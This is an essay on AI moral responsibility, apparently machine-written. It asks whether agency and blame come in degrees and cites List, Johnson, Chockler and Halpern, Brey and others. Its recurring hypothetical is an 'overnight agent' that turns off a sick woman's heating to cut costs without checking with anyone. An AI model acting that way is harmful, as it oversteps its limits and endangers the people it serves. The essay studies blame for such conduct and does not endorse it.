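Partly blaming an artificial agent would be consistent with how we treat people. A 14-year-old who robs a shop seems less blameworthy than an adult robber because she responds to fewer moral reasons, but she still deserves some blame. If her capacities explain why she deserves partial blame, a machine with similar capacities should deserve it too, unless another difference between them matters.

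List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible". An entity must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgements. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to judge its options. It must have enough control to choose between them. List says that someone who had been brainwashed would certainly not be fully responsible, which leaves room for partial responsibility when an entity only partly meets the conditions.

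The overnight agent had the information, since it could read the family's messages. Whether it had control is less certain. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses an earlier version of the three conditions and argues that language models fail the control condition because they can represent a moral judgement without being able to act on it. This objection is stronger against a chatbot than against the overnight agent, which could have kept the house warm by leaving the boiler alone. But we don't know whether the agent's moral judgements can govern what it does, and tests of current models provide little evidence about this.

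List's main reason for taking machine responsibility seriously is that we already hold companies responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts didn't seem to hold any individual adequately responsible. List, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that a group's responsibility doesn't reduce to that of its members. A well-run company can discuss whether a plan is wrong, change it in response to criticism and give reasons for its decision. If a company can be responsible, List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't be.

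Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that machines can. Designers decide in advance which beliefs and desires a machine will act on, so he compares it to a victim of covert manipulation. People also design companies, but a company makes its choices through human members who can choose freely. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a loose enough design might be responsible.

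That concession matters for language models because developers don't choose all of the models' priorities. Nobody at the company chose how much weight the overnight agent would give to a weak chest. Upbringing also shapes people's desires before they can choose them, and we don't usually treat it as manipulation. Courtenage's argument therefore applies best to machines whose designers intended the behaviour that caused the harm. The comparison with companies shows that a responsible agent need not be human, but it doesn't show that any existing AI agent meets List's conditions, even in part.

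### Why people and organisations might answer alone

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that a machine never acts alone. Its designer sets how it responds to inputs, its user puts it to work, and its behaviour carries out what they began. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it exploded. She concludes that machines matter morally in a way that natural objects don't, because people have built purposes into them, but that this doesn't make them moral agents.

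Johnson also considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of getting in. In time, its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. Johnson says this doesn't affect her argument and only means that they took a risk by making and using a program they didn't fully understand. Likewise, the daughter can't excuse herself by saying she had no idea what the agent might do, because leaving an unpredictable agent in charge of a sick woman's heating was part of what she did wrong.

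This is a good argument for continuing to hold designers and users responsible, but it doesn't show that the machine has no responsibility. To show that, Johnson relies on the claim that computers can't freely form an intention to act. She says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. Our ignorance supports only the weaker conclusion that we shouldn't assume computers are moral agents.

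Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, rely less on freedom and more on how organisations work. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost when an organisation uses AI. Suppose a council uses a model to assess benefit claims, and after a wrongful refusal nobody can say who approved it. They would blame the way people designed the system and the office, not AI as such. The council could have made a named official answerable for each refusal and given her the means to check the model's assessments.

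They also give a reason for keeping machines out of such arrangements. Accountability depends on rewards and penalties, so it works only on beings that respond to them. Officials respond because they can suffer, value their time and want to be promoted. This is a reason not to make the model accountable in the official's place, but it doesn't settle whether the model can be responsible in ways that don't involve penalties.

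Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, likewise counts people and suitably organised institutions, such as states, as moral agents, but not current machines. She thinks these machines lack "reflexive autonomy", which involves reflecting on one's reasons and acting on the result. She explicitly limits this judgment to current systems, so it could change as they do. She also worries that AI tools are already changing how people see their own responsibility, including in war.

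*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a firmer position, placing moral responsibility entirely with people and institutions. It compares AI with early automata and with mythical figures such as Talos and the Golem, and finds that all have limited autonomy, delegated authority and some means of being overridden. The comparison shows that worries about delegation are old, but old stories are poor evidence about whether a real machine could deserve blame.

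A rule that a person must always answer for what a machine does could be right even if the machine were partly to blame. Similarly, a head nurse can answer for everything that happens on her ward while another nurse is also to blame for giving the wrong drug.

### Duties that grow with the machine's abilities

If the overnight agent were what Semler calls a deontic moral agent, it could do wrong without being blameworthy. Its makers and users might then have duties like those of parents. Besides keeping the grandson away from the boiler, his parents should explain why leaving his grandmother in the cold is wrong, and check that he has understood before they trust him with the controls again. Unlike a thermostat, an agent that can grasp moral reasons needs similar teaching. Its developer should train it to notice danger to people, test whether it does so during other tasks, and limit what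 it can control until it does.

An employer's liability for an employee is another model. In a footnote, List quotes a referee who points out that courts judge negligence by an objective standard. If an AI agent fell below that standard while serving its user's purposes, the user could be liable in a similar way, even if the agent did not understand moral reasons.

The parent and employer models give different results as machines improve. Parents answer for less as their children mature, and List notes that they normally aren't responsible for what their adult children do. An employer can still be liable for harm caused by a clerk who is fully competent and fully to blame. Parents' duties shrink because they lose control over their children, who gain a right to run their own lives. A company that updates its agent and decides what it can access keeps that control and continues to make money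 from the agent. Unless the agent has interests that give it a claim to independence, there is little reason to release the company from responsibility as the agent improves. The employer model is therefore better for deciding who answers for a harm, though the parent model is better for training, since employers mostly hire people someone else brought up.

One could object that the machine's wrongdoing adds nothing to its developer's duties. A chainsaw can't do wrong, yet its manufacturer has demanding duties because it can cut off a leg. The developer's duties seem to depend similarly on what the agent can do, what it can learn and how badly it might go wrong. They would stay the same even if philosophers decided that its acts were not strictly wrong. Wrongdoing might make a difference afterwards, if it means somebody owes the old woman an apology and not just sympathy, but a careless developer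 would owe her an apology anyway. We can therefore be more confident that the agent's abilities increase its developer's duties than that its wrongdoing does.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system could itself be held responsible or its legal representatives took on full responsibility for it. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring responsibility to representatives depends on principles of group responsibility that need their own justification. If he is right, regulators can set duties for developers without first deciding what kind of agent a machine is.

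### Whether partial agency narrows the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. In a passage that List quotes, he argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't in principle predict what the machines will do, so it isn't fair to hold them responsible for it. He thought society would have to either accept the gap or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. In 2007, Sparrow argued that as weapons become more autonomous, it becomes less fair to blame their designers or the officer who ordered their use, and that nobody can punish a weapon. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer, who might have to answer for something she couldn't control.

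List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, and what counts as unpredictable changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he expected. It was hard to say whether he had been negligent because such programs were new. The same excuse would fail today because everyone in the field knows what worms can do. Similarly, the first developer whose agent turns off a sick person's heating may be able to say that nobody foresaw it, but later developers will not, because they will know it has happened before.

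List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. There is a gap if something with only minimal agency does an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done it would have been responsible. A thermostat isn't even a minimal agent, so its failure may involve bad luck or carelessness but no gap. A machine that pursues goals and chooses its own steps can create one. If a later machine could be fully responsible for its acts, the gap would close. Increasing a machine's agency could therefore open a gap first and narrow it only later.

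The three views disagree about the responsibility gap in intermediate cases. If partial agency brings partial blame, a machine like the overnight agent has already begun to narrow the gap. If only people and organisations can be held responsible, the gap remains whenever they took proper care. Semler's distinction implies that the gap is more troubling if the agent can do wrong but can't be blamed.

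Giving developers more duties makes gaps in responsibility rarer but can't rule them out. The agent might still find a way to turn off the heating even if the developer tested it thoroughly and the daughter set sensible limits. Families accept that a seven-year-old can do something cruel even though his parents did everything right. A similar gap is harder to accept when a company chose to sell the agent for profit. But we can't close the gap just by declaring the agent responsible. As List says, the lack of a responsible human doesn't make a hurricane responsible for the damage it does.

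### Why blaming the agent need not excuse anyone

List describes a responsibility gap as a case where the total human responsibility falls short of the harm. This suggests that every harm calls for a certain total of blame and that a machine could supply what is missing. Michael Zimmerman criticised this way of thinking in 1985, and philosophers now call it the "pie fallacy". A person's responsibility for an outcome depends on their own relation to it, not on how responsible anyone else is.

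Someone can be less responsible for a harm because what they did was not enough to cause it, even when another person's involvement seems to be the reason. Suppose a man lights the fuse of a bomb outside his enemy's house, but the fuse goes out. A passer-by who also hates the enemy relights it, and the enemy dies. The first man seems less responsible for the death than if his own flame had reached the bomb. But his responsibility would seem just as reduced if lightning had relit the fuse, and nobody can blame lightning, so the passer-by's blame is not what reduces it.

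We can test the daughter's case in the same way, by changing only whether the agent has enough moral understanding to be partly blameworthy while keeping what she knew and what both of them did the same. Her responsibility should not change. The agent's abilities could still affect it indirectly. If the agent had looked after her mother well for three winters, trusting it would have been more reasonable, and she would be less to blame. But three good winters with an ordinary thermostat would excuse her for the same reason.

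So someone can blame the agent in part and still blame the daughter and the developer as much as before. Companies could still use their machines as scapegoats, because mock jurors and other volunteers often do treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. That is a reason to be careful about how we talk about machines, but it isn't evidence that they can't be blameworthy. Since blame isn't a fixed amount, there is also less reason to use the agent's partial blame to fill the gap left when the developer deserves none.

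### A formula for degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to calculate degrees of responsibility. A party gets 0 if it did not cause the outcome and 1/(k + 1) if it did, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make its act decisive.

Suppose 11 people all vote for the same candidate. No single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have had to switch sides, making the vote 6 to 5, before any one voter's choice was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6 to 5, each winning vote was already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) confirms. Those six degrees add up to 6, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total.

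We can apply the formula to a machine and a person who reviews its work. In one version of the heating case, the agent sends its plan to the daughter for approval, and she approves it without reading it. The house goes cold only because both failed. In another version, the agent switches off the boiler without asking, just as the daughter lets the prepaid gas run out. Either failure alone would have left the house cold. We would have to change one to make the other decisive, so k is 1.

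| What went wrong | Machine | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes switching off the boiler, and the daughter approves | 1 | 1 |
| The agent switches off the boiler, and the daughter lets the gas run out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A faulty thermostat cuts the boiler, and the daughter ignores its alarm | 1 | 1 |
| A faulty thermostat cuts the boiler, and the daughter lets the gas run out | 1/2 | 1/2 |

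Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the thermostat the same figures as the agent because it measures how an event contributed to an outcome, whether or not an agent was behind the event. They say they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral responsibility. We would therefore have to decide whether the agent can be morally responsible at all before treating its score as a degree of moral responsibility.

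The formula is also questionable as a measure of people's responsibility. It halves the daughter's figure when the agent's act would have been enough without hers, but the case of the two lodgers suggests that this doesn't make her less to blame. The formula doesn't track how much each party contributed, either. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a case where one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls only one. If the first can split his votes, his degree of responsibility is 1 and the second voter's is still 1/2.

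Chockler and Halpern separately define a party's "degree of blame" as, roughly, the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the overnight agent had estimated a 10 per cent chance that its act would be decisive in putting the old woman in hospital, its degree of blame would also be 1/10.

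Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. If the agent never opened the message about the weak chest, its estimate might have been close to zero. To give it a higher figure, we would have to say that it should have opened the message. That makes sense only if the agent can have duties, which is part of the dispute.

### Which entity the family would blame

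When the family blames the lodger, it is clear whom they mean, but "the agent" could refer to at least three things. One is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Copies of the same weights may have left the boiler on in ten thousand other homes that night. Another is the running instance that read this family's messages and chose to turn off their boiler, but it may have stopped running before anybody woke up. A third is the product, which combines the weights with the company's instructions, tools and permissions. Blaming the product comes close to blaming the company.

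Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea that we can count AI systems the way we count people. How we count also affects Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. Suppose the product runs three copies of the model, which decide each step by majority vote, and all three vote to switch off the boiler. One other vote would have to change before any copy's vote was decisive, so each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if we count the three copies as one agent, that agent's degree is 1.

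Different kinds of responsibility also seem to fit different candidates. If the agent has anything like a character, such as a lasting tendency to put money before health, it is in the weights. The reasons for that night's decision are in the records of the instance. A ban would have to apply to the product, since banning an instance that has already stopped would achieve nothing. The lodger's character, reasons and liability to punishment all belong to one person, but a machine might have some of each kind of responsibility without any single candidate having them all.

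Companies offer a partial model for blaming a system that changes over time. A company remains the same company when its staff change, because its rules, records and property connect what it did last year with what it does now. A product could have similar continuity if its developer kept a record of each version. But if the developer replaced the weights after the product caused harm, the product would keep its name and lose the tendency that caused the harm. It would be odd to keep blaming the product for that tendency, but it would still make sense to ask the developer why it sold the earlier version.

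### What partial blame would consist of

With people, partial blame usually means a milder form of full blame, such as a shorter prison sentence or less anger. This doesn't work for a machine if sanctions mean nothing to it, because milder sanctions would make no difference to it either.

Some agents might respond to penalties in a limited way. An agent told to keep household costs down could avoid a step that carried a £500 fine, but only because the fine would raise the total. It would be treating the fine as a price. Companies often do the same, but a fine on a company also leaves its owners and staff worse off, and they can press it to behave better.

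Blame doesn't always involve sanctions, however. The old woman might blame her late husband for never insulating the house, although nobody can punish him or ask him to explain. Her blame consists mainly of the judgement that he should have taken more care of her. The family could likewise judge that the overnight agent had a good reason to leave the heating on and gave that reason too little weight. This judgement could come in degrees. The better the agent understood the danger, and the more easily it could have acted on that understanding, the worse its failure was.

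But the husband's neglect reflects badly on him because he was once able to care about his wife. If the agent can't take anyone seriously, the family's judgement may mean only that it made a bad decision, as we might say of a chess program that loses its queen. To defend partial blame, one would have to show that the agent's mistake involved some disregard for the old woman and was not just a bad choice of how to save money. We don't yet have good evidence that any AI agent can disregard someone in this way, but the family can already ask the developer why it let the agent turn off the heating without checking with anyone.

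## Whether grading agency settles the dispute or moves it

If moral agency comes in degrees, the family could stop arguing about whether the overnight agent is a moral agent and instead measure how much it has of each relevant capacity. Grading settles the dispute if two people who agree on a machine's scores must also agree on how to treat it, and only moves the dispute if they can still disagree.

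### One profile, two verdicts

Suppose that Ruth, who holds the standard view, and Omar, a functionalist, investigate what happened to the old woman. Both accept researchers' scores for the overnight agent, which are invented for this example: 0.9 for planning, 0.8 for recognising moral reasons and 0.6 for acting on them. They also agree that the agent isn't conscious, so it scores 0 for consciousness.

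Omar and Ruth first have to decide which scores matter. Both ignore planning, because burglars can plan well too. Omar averages the scores for recognising moral reasons and acting on them, and ignores consciousness. Ruth thinks consciousness is an entry condition, so nothing without it is a moral agent to any degree. A third investigator might compromise by counting consciousness as one of three dimensions.

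| How the investigator treats consciousness | Result now | Result if the other two scores rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.70 | 1 |
| Counts it as one dimension of three | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Makes it an entry condition | 0 | 0 |

Better performance would not change Ruth's result. Philosophers argue about entry conditions on grounds that don't depend on machines' scores. In *Artificial Persons*, for example, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that Rawls's two capacities, for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, can make something a person even if it has no feelings. They add that requiring feelings would impose a controversial view of the mind on citizens who could reasonably reject it.

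Ruth and Omar may also disagree about what scores zero. Omar might reserve zero for a machine that doesn't respond to its surroundings at all, so even a learning thermostat would score above it. Ruth thinks a dog has many capacities but no moral agency. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) observes that a focus on moral agency sets a particularly high threshold, even in accounts that otherwise put agency on a continuum. Fourie adds that a profile leaves open whether the agency is moral or legal.

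Even if Ruth gave up her entry condition, she and Omar could still weigh the scores differently, which can reverse a ranking. If they agreed on a total, they would still have to decide what it permits. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current AI systems are persons, but they describe a similar choice for people who agreed that a future system was a person. Those people could give it the same rights and responsibilities as humans, or they could work out new ones, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same person over time and in why they cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer working out new ones.

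So a profile can pass the test when people have already agreed on a rule that connects scores with treatment, but not by itself. A breath test settles whether a driver is over the limit because the law has fixed the limit, but it couldn't have settled what the limit should be. Ruth and Omar have no such rule for blame, and choosing one would restart their argument.

### What a shared scale assumes

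Putting the agent and the lodger on one scale may already favour Omar. In *Artificial moral agents*, Fossa (2018) contrasts two approaches. On the continuity approach, artificial and human moral agents do not differ significantly in kind. On the discontinuity approach, which draws on Deborah Johnson and Joanna Bryson, they differ essentially, and we should understand the machines through our relationship to the things we make.

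Fossa thinks that people trying to build ethical machines have to assume continuity, but he favours discontinuity because he thinks it gives a clearer picture of what artificial moral agents are, how to deal with the problems they raise, and how building them differs from moral philosophy. Someone who agrees with him could accept every score in the agent's profile as an accurate description of a product without treating high scores as progress towards human moral agency.

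These reasons will mostly persuade people who already think there is an essential difference. Semler calls the capacity that Fossa thinks machines lack "value-setting agency". If that is the difference, researchers could add it to the profile and give the overnight agent zero for it. Ruth and Omar would then have to decide, as they did with consciousness, whether the zero rules out moral agency or only lowers the total.

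Semler also doubts that moral agency should be placed on a continuum. She cites one proposal that puts human moral agents at one end and things like speed bumps at the other, and sees no clear reason to put them on the same spectrum or to think that technical progress alone brings machines closer to us. She borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's analogy that learning to climb higher trees won't help anyone reach the moon. The analogy explains why a machine's score can rise without the machine getting closer to moral agency, though it doesn't prove that machines can't become moral agents.

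People may also use the same scale for different things. Semler sorts theories of artificial moral agency into three groups:

- Separatist theories use "artificial moral agent" for something other than a moral agent in the philosophers' sense. Wallach and Allen, for example, want machines that behave as if they were moral agents.
- Revisionist theories change the definition of moral agency so that machines can qualify, as Floridi and Sanders do.
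- Accommodating theories keep the traditional concept and ask whether machines could meet it. Johnson says they can't, while List says they could.

Suppose a developer announces that its agent has reached 70 per cent of full moral agency. A separatist might take this to mean that the agent behaves acceptably in 70 per cent of test cases. Someone with an accommodating theory would take it to mean that the agent has much of what makes the lodger a moral agent, which is a far bigger claim. Semler warns that using one term for both makes people misunderstand each other and credit machines with moral agency they don't have. A percentage could make this worse, because it looks precise whichever meaning the developer intended.

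### Where grading helps

Grading can still get rid of disagreements that are only about words. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that many positions in the debate conflict much less than they seem to, because people use different concepts of moral agency. One way to check is to describe a machine's capacities without the words "moral agent" and see what people still disagree about. Floridi and Sanders would call the learning thermostat a moral agent and Semler wouldn't, but they could all agree about everything it can do and that nobody should blame it. Ruth and Omar would still disagree about blaming the overnight agent, so their disagreement isn't merely verbal.

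A profile also points researchers to abilities they can test, and both Ruth and Omar could use the results. But measuring agency more precisely need not answer the moral question. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) offers a formal way to identify "minimal agency", but adds that having it does not necessarily give a system moral status.

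The greatest benefit of grading may be that each practice can have its own threshold. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes something similar for moral patients. It describes two ways to grade protection. One gives every being the same kinds of protection but counts some beings' protections for less, and the other gives different kinds of protection at different levels. The paper's own thresholds work the second way, so stronger evidence of consciousness brings new obligations. Because each threshold concerns a particular obligation, no one has to decide how much a being matters overall.

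The family could treat agency the same way. They might let an agent control the boiler only if it kept the house warm in 999 of 1,000 simulated nights when somebody was ill. Ruth and Omar could both accept this rule, whatever they think about consciousness. If Ruth wanted a stricter limit, they would be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, not about what moral agency is. Once they agreed on a limit, the agent's score would settle whether they let it control the boiler.

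Grading therefore works best for practices such as supervision, which depend only on what a machine can reliably do. It works much less well for blame, because Ruth and Omar disagree about whether those abilities are enough to make a machine deserve it.

### The comparison with animal consciousness

Scientists who study animals have had a similar argument about scales. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, reject the idea of ranking species from less to more conscious. They think it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They instead give each species a profile with five dimensions:

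- how detailed its perception is in each sense
- how finely it experiences things as good or bad
- how unified its experience is at any one time
- how well its experience is connected over time
- how aware it is of itself as distinct from the world

Elephants, for instance, probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision, and a single total would hide this.

The dimensions also suggest experiments. Rats will tolerate a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests they weigh sweetness against cold. Nearly all pigeons fail to transfer what they learn with one eye to the other when the object is in certain parts of their visual field. This bears on whether a bird has one stream of experience or two.

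But these profiles mainly describe how consciousness varies "for conscious entities", as *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* puts it. Which animals are conscious is a separate question. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later ten-dimensional framework by Dung and Newen that addresses both questions but keeps them distinct.

Birch and colleagues could concentrate on how animals differ partly because many scientists already agreed that mammals, birds and octopuses have nervous systems complex enough for conscious experience. There is no comparable agreement that any machine is a moral agent. This affects what we can infer from the same behaviour. When a rat weighs sweetness against cold, it is reasonable to wonder how the choice feels. A heating program can weigh comfort against the price of gas, but few people would conclude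 that it feels anything.

The comparison therefore supports using profiles instead of a single ranking, but it doesn't help Ruth and Omar decide whether the agent belongs among the beings they are comparing. Animal profiles also don't settle how to treat animals, since two people could agree completely about a crow's experiences and still disagree about whether anyone may cage it.

### Asking which practices machines should join

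Behdadi and Munthe would advise Ruth and Omar to change the question. They want philosophers to stop asking what makes something a moral agent and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The answer would depend on things like the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do, and how including it would affect people's relationships with one another.

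They also argue, as a precaution, that when we are unsure we should risk treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one, rather than risk excluding a real moral agent. A similar argument is persuasive for moral patients, since wrongly excluding a being that can suffer could be terrible for it. Wrongly excluding an adult from moral life is also serious, because she loses the respect of people who no longer expect her to answer for herself. But unless the overnight agent has interests, it is unclear what it would lose if nobody held it responsible. Including it by mistake could help its developer avoid blame. Criminal courts also take the opposite approach to uncertainty, since they acquit defendants when there is reasonable doubt.

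Behdadi and Munthe leave open what they call the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude people who belong in it, and a rule that includes all those people may let in machines that don't belong. If the family required empathy before they would blame anyone, they would exclude the overnight agent but perhaps also a psychopathic lodger. If they required only a clear explanation of one's reasons, they might include the agent but exclude some adults with intellectual disabilities who could fairly be blamed. Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how serious the problem is, and suggest that it might sometimes be right to exclude people we now include.

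This problem is hard to solve without asking what the people and machines can do. Semler makes a similar point about theories that base moral standing on relationships. Someone who starts to form a relationship with a voice on the phone will change her mind if she learns it is a recording. The relationship seemed appropriate only because she thought the voice belonged to someone who could take part in it.

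Behdadi and Munthe can accept much of this, because they let arguments about rationality, consciousness and other capacities back in when we decide whom to include. Their approach removes the need for one definition that fits every practice, and for some practices it avoids the original dispute. Ruth and Omar could agree to ask the agent for its reasons simply because its answers help engineers prevent another cold night.

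Blame is different, because many people think it is fair only if someone deserves it. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that rejecting this idea would take a moral argument, not just a new definition. Unless they can provide that argument, Ruth will still want to know whether the agent can deserve blame before she includes the agent.

A more radical proposal would make the agent's profile irrelevant. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that being accountable means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. On this view, no evidence about a machine's behaviour could show that it had such a position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. But an institution would need a reason to give this position to the overnight agent and not to a lift. The most obvious reasons would concern what each can do, which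 is what the profile measures.

### Moral factors instead of moral agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, keeps the traditional concept of a moral agent and adds a second kind of inquiry, which he calls structural ethics, to study whole arrangements of people and things. Anything in an arrangement that helps determine a morally important outcome, or how someone behaves, is a "moral factor". Examples are a dashboard light that gets a driver to wear her seat belt and the police who check that she does.

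This is useful in the heating case. The moral factors include the agent, the daughter's short instruction, the January weather, and a boiler control that didn't require confirmation. An investigator can ask which of these to change without deciding whether the agent is a moral agent. Requiring a person to confirm before the heating is turned off might have prevented the harm, regardless of who or what was to blame.

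Brey worries that calling artefacts moral agents would hide what is distinctive about people. We can reason with a person, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. That contrast is less clear for the overnight agent, since the daughter could tell it why her mother needs the heating and it might change its plan. Brey allows that an advanced system able to deliberate about morality might be a "quasi-moral agent", similar to a moral agent but without the free will and feelings he thinks responsibility requires. Ruth could accept this description, but Omar would ask why responsibility requires feelings.

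Brey's scheme also depends on an answer to the original question, because it divides moral factors into intentional and accidental ones. A speed bump is an intentional factor in slowing traffic because its designers meant it to do that, whereas a pothole is an accidental one. If the lodger turns off the heating to hurt the old woman, he is an intentional factor in her illness. Brey counts an artefact as an accidental factor if its designers and users didn't intend the result, so the overnight agent would be accidental, like the pothole. That is right if the agent can't form intentions of its own, but Ruth and Omar disagree partly about whether it can.
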